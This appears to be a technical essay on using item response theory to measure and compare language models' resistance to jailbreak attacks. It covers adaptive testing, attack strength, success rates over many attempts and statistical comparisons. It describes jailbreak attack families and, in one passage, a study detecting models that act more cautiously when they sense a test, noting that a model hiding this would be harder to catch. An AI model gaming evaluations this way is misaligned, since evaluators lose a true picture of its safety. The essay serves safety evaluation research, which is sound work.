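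The saving was at least 80% wherever adaptive testing reached the target. On HarmBench, however, random selection did just as well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

A short test can reach a correlation of 0.90 and still put neighbouring models in the wrong order. If it swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Such a test can be used to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to decide which of two neighbours is safer.

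Adaptive testing gives each model a different set of prompts, which makes results harder to publish and check. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore also built fixed subsets, adding at each step the item that most reduced the total standard error across the models in their calibration group. These subsets needed 80–99.8% fewer items than the full list. They recommend such methods for benchmarks that will be reused many times, because estimating a and b first requires running the full list on dozens of models. They also warn that a and b describe an item only relative to the models in the study.

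*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to a jailbreak test, with 2,622 attacked prompts and 79 models. Helm and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to 50 of the models and used it to predict the attack success rate of the other 29. Their predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average when they used a new model's responses to five random prompts. They reduced the error to 10.8 points by also comparing the wording of those responses with that of models they had already tested. They scored all responses with a judge that checks only for refusal phrases.

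### Difficulty is not yet attack strength

Most of these studies score one response to a fixed prompt, so their scales don't show what would happen if an attacker tried harder. A prompt may have a high difficulty b because its subject is borderline, because it is cleverly worded or because the judge labels too many responses harmful.

With only one response, the probability in the formula also has a different meaning. If P(safe) is 82%, about 82% of models at that level should respond safely to the item. But each model might respond the same way on every attempt, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their responses at temperature zero. So 1 − P(safe) is not the per-request success probability p, and a tester can't use it to calculate ASR@N.

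To make it mean p, the tester has to make several attempts on each item at the temperature a real product would use, and fit the number of successes. To bring in attack strength, the tester can treat each pairing of a harmful request with an attack as a separate item and split its difficulty into parts:

b = request term + attack term + budget term.

Psychologists have modeled difficulty as a combination of parts in this way for decades. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) traces these "explanatory" models to Fischer's 1973 work, which added up the mental operations a question requires. The paper notes that the models miss any source of difficulty that experts leave off their list of features.

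The table shows two imaginary requests and two attacks, with a = 1.5 throughout. The request terms are −1 and 0. Using no attack adds 0, the weak attack adds 1 and the strong attack adds 2.5. The budget is one attempt.

| Request | Attack | b | p for a model at θ = 2 | p for a model at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −1 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | Weak | 0 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 1 | Strong | 1.5 | 32% | 2.3% |
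| 2 | None | 0 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 2 | Weak | 1 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 2 | Strong | 2.5 | 68% | 9.5% |

The attack term measures attack strength in the same units as the model's resistance. Raising θ from 2 to 4 more than offsets the weak attack but doesn't quite offset the strong one. The split also reduces the number of difficulty parameters for fifty requests and ten attacks from 500, one per pair, to 59, with one attack as the zero point. This lets a tester predict p for a pair that nobody has tried.

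Real attack terms can differ a lot. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues measured unsafe response rates of 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for several weaker families such as encoding tricks. The odds of success at 35.7% are about four times the odds at 12.0%. With a = 1.5, that ratio corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 in the attack term. The true difference is probably larger, because averaging over models and requests of varying difficulty shrinks the measured gap between attacks.

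Standard software can fit such a split. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a similar model to 20,812 attacks and the responses to them, to learn how the instructions given to testers affect their success. Each target model, area of risk and source template had its own adjustment, and these played much the same roles as θ, the request term and the attack term. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) instead measures an attacker's strength by its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and predicts the success rate from the gap between the attacking and target models' scores. This works only if a language model writes the attacks, since a fixed template has no test score.

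### The budget term

If attempts are independent, ASR@N follows directly from p, so we don't need to estimate a budget term. When Np is small, making N attempts multiplies the odds of success by about N, which is equivalent to raising b, the difficulty of resisting the attack, by ln(N)/a. With a = 1.5, ten attempts raise b by about 1.5. Ten attempts with the weak attack in the table would then be as hard to resist as one attempt with the strong attack.

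This equivalence breaks down as success becomes likely. If a(θ − b) = 6, p is 0.25%. For 10 attempts, the shortcut and the exact formula both give a success probability of 2.4%, but for 1,000 attempts the shortcut gives 71% and the exact formula 92%. Estimating p from single attempts and then applying 1 − (1 − p)^N is therefore better.

An estimated budget term is useful for attacks that adapt between calls, such as a search that rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The tester would run complete searches at several limits, say 5, 20 and 80 calls, and treat each limit as a separate item. If the attack gains more from each extra call than it would from repeating the same prompt, its budget term will grow faster than ln(N)/a.

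### When the parts don't simply add up

Adding the terms assumes that an attack makes every request harder to refuse by the same amount. The MLCommons results cast doubt on this. Attacks changed the unsafe response rate by −2.6 to +15.1 percentage points, depending on the type of hazard. Averaging over many attacks could produce some of this variation, but Chu and colleagues also found that attacks raised success on hateful requests and lowered it on political ones. Park and colleagues likewise concluded that the effect of a personality prompt comes from its interaction with a particular model and attack.

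The remedy is to add an interaction term for each pair and let the data decide how large it is. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, did this with languages, which are a close parallel because translating a request can itself be an attack. They tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and collected ten responses for each combination, 1.9 million in all. Their model is

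P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

Here b is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the extra difficulty of the language in general. The interaction term τ is the extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that language, and δ is the model's particular strength or weakness in the language. γ, τ and δ are all zero in English. In the jailbreak version, γ would be the attack term, τ would measure whether the attack suits a particular request unusually well, and δ would measure whether a particular model is unusually vulnerable to the attack.

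With so many terms, different sets of values could fit the same results equally well. For example, raising γ for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. To prevent this, the researchers chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

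The split revealed patterns that a single success rate would hide. Harmful requests usually succeed more often in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. The 61 configurations are 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. With one setting per model, the share was almost the same, at 6 of 16. Large values of τ also exposed faults in the test, such as a request about hot-wiring a car that was mistranslated as a request about warming one, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

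The researchers also hid some of the results and tried to predict them. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher probability of being safe to a randomly chosen safe result than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. With a random fifth of the results hidden, the full model scored 0.94, against 0.89 for looking up how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language. With a whole language hidden, it scored 0.875, while methods based on each language's past results fell to chance. But with a whole family of models hidden, the lookup did better, at 0.86 against 0.83. This supports using such a split to predict new combinations of familiar requests and attacks, but gives less support for using it to predict how an unfamiliar family of models will behave.

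### Searching for each model's 50% point

A prompt gives the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of passing it, but a fixed list may contain few such prompts for a very resistant model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which creates these prompts as needed.

Each item combines a harmful request with up to three modifications that make it harder to refuse. The researchers generated 500 random combinations and tried each one 40 times on nine open models. They kept the 293 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted a Rasch model to the counts. Because they made 40 attempts, the fitted probability is for a single attempt, as the success curve requires. Leaving out any one model barely changed the difficulty ranking of the items (rank correlation of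 at least 0.99).

To place a new model, the tester keeps these difficulties fixed and runs an adaptive test. If the estimate falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search tries new combinations and gives each one a score of

1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

where p̂ is the observed pass rate. The score is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 when the model always passes or always fails. An ordinary attack search, by contrast, looks for prompts that succeed as often as possible. The nine reference models then face the new prompts too, which puts those prompts on the existing scale.

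Wang and colleagues tested the search on the reference models. For seven of the nine, the average chance of passing the new prompts on the fitted scale was between 47% and 63%. For the other two it was 71% and 83%, so the search had found prompts that were too easy for them.

They then tried five models from other families. Three were more resistant than any reference model, whose values of θ ran from −0.76 to 1.05. For one of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, the adaptive test gave a θ of 4.91, the full set of 293 items gave 3.60, and adding 47 new prompts near its 50% point gave 3.28. The last estimate has a reported standard error of 0.03, which does not include error in the item difficulties. Those difficulties come from nine less resistant models, which may have failed the new prompts almost every time. For phi-4, the three estimates were much closer together, at 2.76, 2.19 and 2.26.

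### From the scale to the success curve

The scale and the success curve describe the same attempts, so we should be able to derive one from the other. The following derivation comes from the formulas and is not a result from any of these studies.

If P(safe) is the chance of a safe response on a single attempt, then

p = 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = 1/(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

For a well-defended request, a(θ − b) is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and

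p ≈ e^(−a(θ − b)).

When a(θ − b) = 3, this gives 5.0%, and the exact value is 4.7%. At 5, the two agree to within 1%. Taking logarithms gives

log p ≈ ab − aθ.

For a given model, θ is fixed. If a is the same for every item and the difficulties b are normally distributed, p is roughly log-normal. Biroli found this distribution in repeated attempts, and it produces a success curve with a rising exponent.

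Suppose a = 1.5 and θ = 4, and the difficulties have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The typical p is then about 0.25%. The last column shows the average exponent over each tenfold increase in attempts.

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | – |
| 10 | 6% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 32% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1.05 |

In the same derivation, raising θ by 1 divides every small p by e^a, so the attacker needs e^a times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, or about 4.5 times as many when a = 1.5. Attacks on a model at θ = 5 would reach 77% success after roughly 4,500 attempts instead of 1,000. The factor is the same for any distribution of difficulties, as long as a is the same for every item and p is small.

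The value of a probably differs between requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it varied by about a factor of ten within every benchmark. For each extra unit of θ, an attacker needs 1.6 times as many attempts if a = 0.5, and 20 times as many if a = 3. A safer model could then gain a lot on some requests and little on others, and its success curve would change shape as well as move to the right.

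The derivation also relies on the low end of the logistic curve, where success rates are hardest to measure. Forty attempts are too few to distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, so a θ estimated from prompts near the 50% point predicts rare successes only if the formula also holds far from that point.

If safety training only raised θ, the spread of a(θ − b) across requests would not change. By a rough estimate from Biroli's measurements, the spread for Qwen2.5-7B was about 1.8 with safety training and 0.6 without it. The second figure is converted from Biroli's 0.32 for −log p, allowing for the much larger values of p in the version without safety training. Safety training therefore seems to have changed how the requests differ from one another, which a single θ with equal a can't represent.

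## Checking whether the item response scale can be trusted

Item response software gives every model a position θ whether or not the data fit the formula. The formula assumes that one ability explains the responses, that responses to different prompts are independent once we know that ability, and that each prompt has the same difficulty b and discrimination a for every model. The tester also needs enough models to estimate a and b. The tester can check all of this from the table of responses.

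### One ability or several

If one ability drives the responses, models that do well on one safety benchmark should do well on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 134 models with complete results on eight benchmarks. They estimated a separate θ for each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between the eight values.

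A model with one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A second analysis, based on individual responses, also ruled out a single ability, but two abilities did better than three on one of its criteria. They therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The third factor depends on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight benchmarks judged by simple phrase matching, so it may partly reflect the judging method.

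For jailbreaks, the main concern is that θ may reflect how strictly a model refuses requests in general. Models' θ on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models similarly. Each correlated at about −0.7 with θ on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model with a high θ for safety may therefore just refuse more of everything. But a correlation of −0.7 accounts for only about half the variance, so some models may well resist harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. To find them, a tester has to include harmless requests and report separate θs for harmful and harmless requests.

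Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve this. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the opposing scores partly cancelled out. A 25-item adaptive test reproduced the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but a model that refused everything would rank first.

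General ability can also affect a safety score. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates several abilities at once. It was applied to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, safety and general reasoning. A single WildJailbreak score mixes the two, because the harmful jailbreak prompts mostly measured safety, while the harmless prompts, 250 of the 2,250 items, depended more on general reasoning.

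The mixing was worse for WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and counts a model as safe when it fails to provide that knowledge. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and not significantly with safety, so a high position on a WMDP scale may mostly reflect a lack of knowledge. Ai2 cautions that all the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different set of benchmarks could reveal different abilities.

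Even one benchmark can measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) took 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench prompts, hid a fifth of them at random and predicted those from the rest. The ordinary two-parameter model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%.

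However, some of the improvement may have come from the shape of the curve. Stewart and colleagues also tried a single ability with a minimum chance of passing for each prompt, which reached 72%. A judge that sometimes passes harmful responses would create such a minimum, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their HarmBench data this way. A tester should therefore try changing the curve's shape before adding abilities.

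Spagliardi and colleagues fitted an item response model with a single ability to HarmBench results from the same public leaderboard, HELM Safety. They checked the fit by comparing predicted and observed average pass rates for each prompt, which matched closely. But each prompt has its own difficulty parameter b, so the model can match those averages even when responses depend on several abilities. Predicting responses held out from the fitting is a more demanding test. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

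### Prompts that repeat one another

The formula treats every response as independent evidence about θ. This assumption is wrong when prompts share a template or several attacks target the same request, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, made up of 20 requests in five wordings each, all with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b equal to the model's θ. The software treats the prompts as independent and reports a standard error of 0.13. If all five wordings of a request always give the same result, the test has only 20 prompts' worth of evidence, and the standard error should be 0.30. Such near-copies also tend to get a high fitted a because their results match, so adaptive testing selects them more often.

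To check for this, the tester subtracts the predicted probability of a pass from each result (1 or 0), then correlates the differences across models for every pair of prompts. If θ explains everything the prompts have in common, these correlations should be close to zero. With 80 models and 400 independent prompts, though, about 4,000 of the 79,800 pairs would have a correlation above 0.22 or below −0.22 by chance, so it is better to compare the results with data simulated from the fitted model than to use a fixed cut-off. If a group of prompts is dependent, the tester can merge them into one item and score it by the number passed.

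### Too few models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. Its study had 15, and the two-parameter fit did not converge. Estimates of θ ran from −15.9 to 11.1, although nearly all should lie between about −3 and 3. The researchers had used regularisation, which penalises extreme values, to limit a, but this led the software to stretch θ and b instead.

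The safety studies have more models than this, but most still have fewer than 200. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated responses under 18,000 conditions, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, and compared four estimation tools. The classical tools sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks at all. The faster tools could, but they sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

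Both conditions may apply to Spagliardi and colleagues' study. They had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, and on one benchmark most models were bunched near the top. They used variational inference, a fast approximation that was one of the four tools Jiang and colleagues tested.

According to Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and recommend that testers check their own case by simulation:

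1. Fit the item response model to the real data.
2. Use the fitted θ, a and b to simulate a new table of responses of the same size.
3. Fit the item response model again to the simulated table.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the table.

If the second fit can't recover values the tester already knows, the tester has little reason to trust the first fit. Bulut ran a similar check on an item response model of AI coding agents, which pair a language model with a program that gives it tools. In 160 simulated leaderboards, the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But the 95% intervals for pairings that hadn't been run contained the true ability only 82–92% of the time, so they were too narrow, which the difficulty estimates alone wouldn't have shown.

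The split-half test from the previous section uses real responses instead. With regularisation, the top 25 AdvBench items kept 68% of their discrimination, up from 28%, and the share for HarmBench rose from 38% to 76%. The remaining loss matters because information depends on the square of discrimination, a². A test built from those 25 AdvBench items would have less than half the information that the fitted values imply, and the standard error of θ would be about 1.5 times as large.

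A large number of models can also be misleading. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, split them at random into two halves and estimated the difficulty of 14,042 general-knowledge questions in each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. But the entries included only 869 distinct models, from 50 combinations of family and size. A random split puts closely related models in both halves, so the agreement doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family. Keeping each family within one half would be a stricter test.

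Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of models. In simulations for *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), a Rasch-type model recovered question difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers when it used their probabilities of passing. With only a single pass or fail per question, it needed at least 64 test-takers for comparable accuracy. Jailbreak testers who collect many attempts for a success curve already have estimates of these probabilities. But they can't tell from two models whether a prompt is equally hard for other model families, no matter how many attempts they collect.

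### Precision at the top of the scale

Spagliardi and colleagues claim that θ still separates models when their pass rates are bunched near 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of prompts, but their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could therefore be nearly five units apart on the θ scale.

Whether such a gap is reliable depends on how hard the prompts are. For 25 prompts with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the standard error of θ, based only on the information in the responses, is about 0.27 for a model at θ = 1 and 2.7 for a model at θ = 5. A model at θ = 5 has a 94% chance of passing all 25 prompts and a model at θ = 4 has a 76% chance, so the test barely distinguishes them.

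The usual standard normal prior can hide this uncertainty behind a small standard error. With that prior, any model that passes all 25 prompts gets a θ of about 2.7 and a reported standard error of 0.46. If the model's true θ is 5, that estimate is five standard errors too low.

The Anthropic Red Team benchmark has 1,000 prompts, so a pass rate of 0.957 means 43 failures and a pass rate of 0.999 means one. The two models clearly differ, but the raw results show this without the item response scale, since the odds of failure differ by a factor of about 45.

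The size of the gap in θ is much less certain. With one observed failure, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If every prompt had a = 1.5 and a low b, that interval would cover 3.6 units of θ. The difference between one failure and two would not be enough to rank two models with any confidence.

Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error but don't report errors for these top models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) describes a similar gap in work that fits item response models with neural networks, where researchers have reported single best estimates without a calibrated range. It notes that the range matters most when few responses differ, which is the case at the top of a safety scale.

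More precision at the top of the scale requires harder prompts. Ten prompts with a = 1.5 and b = 5 would give a standard error of about 0.42 for a model at θ = 5, about the same as 1,000 prompts with b = 1. HELM Safety has few such hard prompts outside HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of HELM Safety's other sets of harmful requests, and almost every model passed almost every prompt.

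### Prompts that are harder for one family

A prompt shows differential item functioning when models with the same θ but from different groups have different chances of passing it. Attacks can easily cause this, for example when an attacker develops a prompt by trying it on models from one family. Suppose such a prompt has a = 1.5 for all models, but b = 2.5 for the targeted family and b = 1 for the others. At θ = 2, a model from the targeted family responds safely only 32% of the time, compared with 82% for a model from another family.

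A test with many prompts that target one model family would make that family look weak against attacks in general. The results would still reflect the risk from an attacker who targets that family, so the tester has to decide which threat the scale should represent.

A low pass rate alone doesn't show differential item functioning, because the model family may simply be less resistant. In Feng and colleagues' tests, random letter changes had similar success rates on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts, but machine-written suffixes did much better on Llama. The suffix generator had been trained using a close relative of that Llama model. This could be differential item functioning, but with only two attacks, we can't tell whether the suffixes are unusually strong against Llama or the letter changes are unusually strong against GPT-4.1-mini.

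Stewart and colleagues looked for this in HarmBench by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by fitted ability and checked, for each prompt, whether one developer's models passed more often than the other's within the same band. To decide how large a gap had to be to count, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer had no effect.

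Stewart and colleagues flagged a handful of prompts, but most of the flags disappeared when they matched models on ability with the same kind of request instead of overall ability. This suggests that the single score masked differences between kinds of request, and that few individual prompts were unusual. With 32 models in three bands, though, the test could have missed all but large effects, and Stewart and colleagues don't claim that their groups were big enough.

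A more precise method aligns the two groups' scales using anchor items, which the tester has reason to think are equally hard for both groups. The tester then measures how far each remaining item's b shifts between the groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method to compare translated versions of a maths test and a general-knowledge test. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They traced much of the instability to particular items that shifted in translation. Anchors can also differ in difficulty between groups, so a jailbreak tester should avoid using prompts developed on any of the models being compared.

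The same study found that discrimination (a) was much less stable than difficulty (b). On a measure of agreement between languages that runs from 0 to 1, the maths items scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues then used half of the general-knowledge items to rank held-out models. The median correlation with the full ranking was 1.00 when they chose items by difficulty alone, but 0.83 when they also used discrimination. These are tests of capability, but if discrimination is equally unstable for jailbreak prompts, adaptive testing will be vulnerable because it favours items with high discrimination.

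### Models that don't fit the scale

Some models' responses may not fit the scale even when the items do. Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its θ. Suppose a model's θ implies a 95% chance of passing each of five easy prompts and a 25% chance of passing each of five hard ones. Passing all the easy prompts and one hard one is unremarkable. Passing two easy ones and four hard ones also makes six passes, but is about 18,500 times less likely. If every prompt has the same a, both patterns give the same θ, so only person-fit would distinguish them.

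An unusual pattern might mean that the model saw the hard prompts in training, that it is especially weak on one subject, that the judge misread its style of answer, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. The statistic doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the responses.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the last possibility by telling models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They used 196 HarmBench prompts and set the threshold so that person-fit would flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only on its weakest subject, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched on the caution. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because the responses looked like those of a model that really was more resistant.

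Uniform caution typically raised θ by 1.69, and comparing θ with the same model's earlier θ caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution. This comparison requires an earlier result from when the model was behaving normally, so a new model that is more cautious in every test than in real use could pass both checks. A model that had learned to hide the difference would probably also be harder to catch than one following a system prompt.

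### Updating the scale and reporting raw rates

In their summary of the work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. Shared anchor items let the tester recalibrate without losing the link to earlier results. Suppose a set of anchors has an average b of 0.4 in the original calibration and −0.3 in a new one with more resistant models. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties is the same in both, adding 0.7 to every new θ and b puts them on the original scale. (If the spread differs, the new values also need stretching or shrinking.)

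The tester should then look at each anchor separately. If most shift by about 0.7 and one shifts by 3, developers may have trained their newer models to resist that published prompt. That training may not make other attacks easier to resist, so the prompt should no longer serve as an anchor.

A tester who doubts the scale can still use it to choose prompts and then report ordinary pass rates, which don't give a failed item more weight just because its fitted discrimination, a, is high. Ai2 found that the most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same picture of which models were stronger as the full set. The benchmark's ordinary average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on randomly held-out questions.

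Raw pass rates are comparable only if every model faces the same prompts. An adaptive test gives each model prompts that it has about a 50% chance of passing, so a strong model and a weak one may both have raw pass rates close to 50%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore use adaptive results to predict the pass rate on the full list. A tester can check these predictions by running the full list on a few models.

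Even with a fixed subset, the raw pass rate describes only those prompts, because the selection leaves out many that nearly every model passes or fails. Ai2 also warns that someone could use the same item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass. Testers who report results on a subset should state how they chose it and also give the pass rate on a random sample of the full list.

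## Comparing models and judging published rankings

When a tester runs the same attack on two models, one almost always has a lower attack success rate. That model may be safer, but the gap may also be due to chance, or the attack may have suited the other model better. Statistical methods can account for chance, but it is harder to check whether the attack suited one model better, because that depends on how the attack was built and tuned.

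### Comparing two models request by request

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 requests to models A and B, with the same attack and budget. The attack succeeds on 24 requests against A and 17 against B. If we treat these as two separate samples, the standard error of the 7-point gap is 5.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 18 points.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same requests. Suppose 12 requests succeeded against both models and 71 against neither. Another 12 succeeded only against A, and 5 only against B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating a difference for each request before averaging. Here the difference is 1 for the 12 requests that broke only A, −1 for the 5 that broke only B, and 0 for the rest. The average is still 7 points, and its standard error is

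(standard deviation of the differences) / √K.

This is 0.41/10, or 4.1 points, so the interval now runs from −1 to 15. Without pairing, the tester would need about twice as many requests for an interval this narrow. Pairing helps because requests that are hard to break on one model tend to be hard on the other, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty.

With so few informative requests, an exact test is safer than an approximate interval. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the 17 requests that jailbroke only one of them would be equally likely to have jailbroken either. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, would then be 0.14. This is the test's p-value, which is unrelated to the per-request success probability p. If just one request had gone the other way, making the split 13 to 4, the p-value would have been 0.049, just below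 the usual 5% threshold for significance.

A p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that the models are equally safe either, since the interval includes gaps as large as 15 points. To show that they are about equally safe, the tester must choose a margin in advance, say 5 points, and check that the whole interval, usually a 90% interval for such tests, lies inside it. If the models are equally safe but disagree on 17% of requests, the tester needs about 580 requests for an 80% chance of passing this check.

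### How many requests a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size. For two separate samples with success rates near r, the smallest gap that a test with K requests per model detects 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(2r(1 − r)/K).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With r = 20% and K = 100, the gap is 16 percentage points. The table also gives figures for paired tests, assuming the models disagree on 17% of requests, and for a study that compares ten models with one another.

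| Comparison | Smallest gap detected with 100 requests | Requests per model to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, unpaired | 16 points | 1,000 |
| Two models, paired | 11 points | 530 |
| Ten models, unpaired | 23 points | 2,150 |
| Ten models, paired | 17 points | 1,140 |

The last two rows are higher because ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally vulnerable, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would still produce about two false differences on average, with a roughly 60% chance of at least one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of pairs, so a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0011.

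*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. The library offers two less severe corrections and applies them to every pair, including those the user might prefer not to report. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps it reports. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0016, 0.004 and 0.010, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method accepts two gaps, and Benjamini and Hochberg's accepts four.

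*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the 250 results per model are independent, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 21 pairs, so most of the 14 are probably real. We can't tell which ones, though the two pairs with reported p-values below 0.001 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold. The tests also treated each model's results as a separate sample. If every model faced the same prompts, paired tests would probably have been more sensitive.

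Corrected comparisons also show how uncertain a rank is. If four of the ten ranked models are clearly safer than model F and three are clearly less safe, F could rank anywhere from fifth to seventh, so a leaderboard that lists it as sixth is too precise.

### Repeated attempts and whole curves

When each request gets many attempts, the tester calculates the request's contribution to ASR@N for each model and subtracts one from the other. The request is still the unit of analysis, even if the test includes several wordings of a request or tries several attacks on it. The tester can average the differences within each request first, provided every request has the same number of attempts and attacks.

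Ignoring this grouping understates the standard error, as it does for a single model. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. An interval reported as 95% would then contain the true value only 57–76% of the time.

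To compare two success curves, the tester can resample whole requests, keeping both models' records for each request together, and recalculate the gap between them at every budget. Suppose this gives the following results, where a positive gap means A is easier to jailbreak.

| Attempts (N) | Gap in ASR@N | Standard error | 95% interval at this N alone | 95% band for all three budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
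| 1 | 3 points | 1.2 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| 10 | 9 points | 3.5 | 2.1 to 15.9 | 0.9 to 17.1 |
| 100 | 8 points | 4.5 | −0.8 to 16.8 | −2.4 to 18.4 |

The band is wider because it has to contain the true gap at all three budgets at once. To set its width, the tester goes through the resamples, divides the error at each budget by that budget's standard error, and keeps the largest result from each resample. The 95th percentile of these values, 2.3 in this example, replaces the usual 1.96.

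Which interval to use depends on the claim. A tester who picks the budget with the most striking gap after looking at the curve needs the band. The ordinary intervals are enough to support the claim that A is easier to jailbreak at every budget, because that claim fails if even one of them includes zero. Here it fails because the interval at 100 attempts includes zero.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of attacks. A study with 11 attacks has only a small sample of the ways to jailbreak a model, however many requests it uses. A simple check is to recalculate the ranking 11 times, leaving out a different attack each time. If leaving out an attack changes the order, the ranking depends on that attack.

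### How the choice of attack can favour one model

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with the same 50 requests. Under nested fiction, Qwen3 looked weakest, with an attack success rate of 50%, compared with 32% for Vicuna and 30% for Llama 2. Under AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through genetic search, Vicuna looked weakest at 64%, while Qwen3 scored 46% and Llama 2 scored 0%. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks might not realize that the ranking depended on that choice.

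Their rewriting attack also varied in strength between targets, because each target model rewrote the prompts itself and judged whether its own answers were refusals. The attack succeeded on 64% of requests against Vicuna, 4% against Qwen3 and none against Llama 2. A model that refuses to rewrite a harmful prompt weakens this attack on itself, but a real attacker would use a different model for the rewriting.

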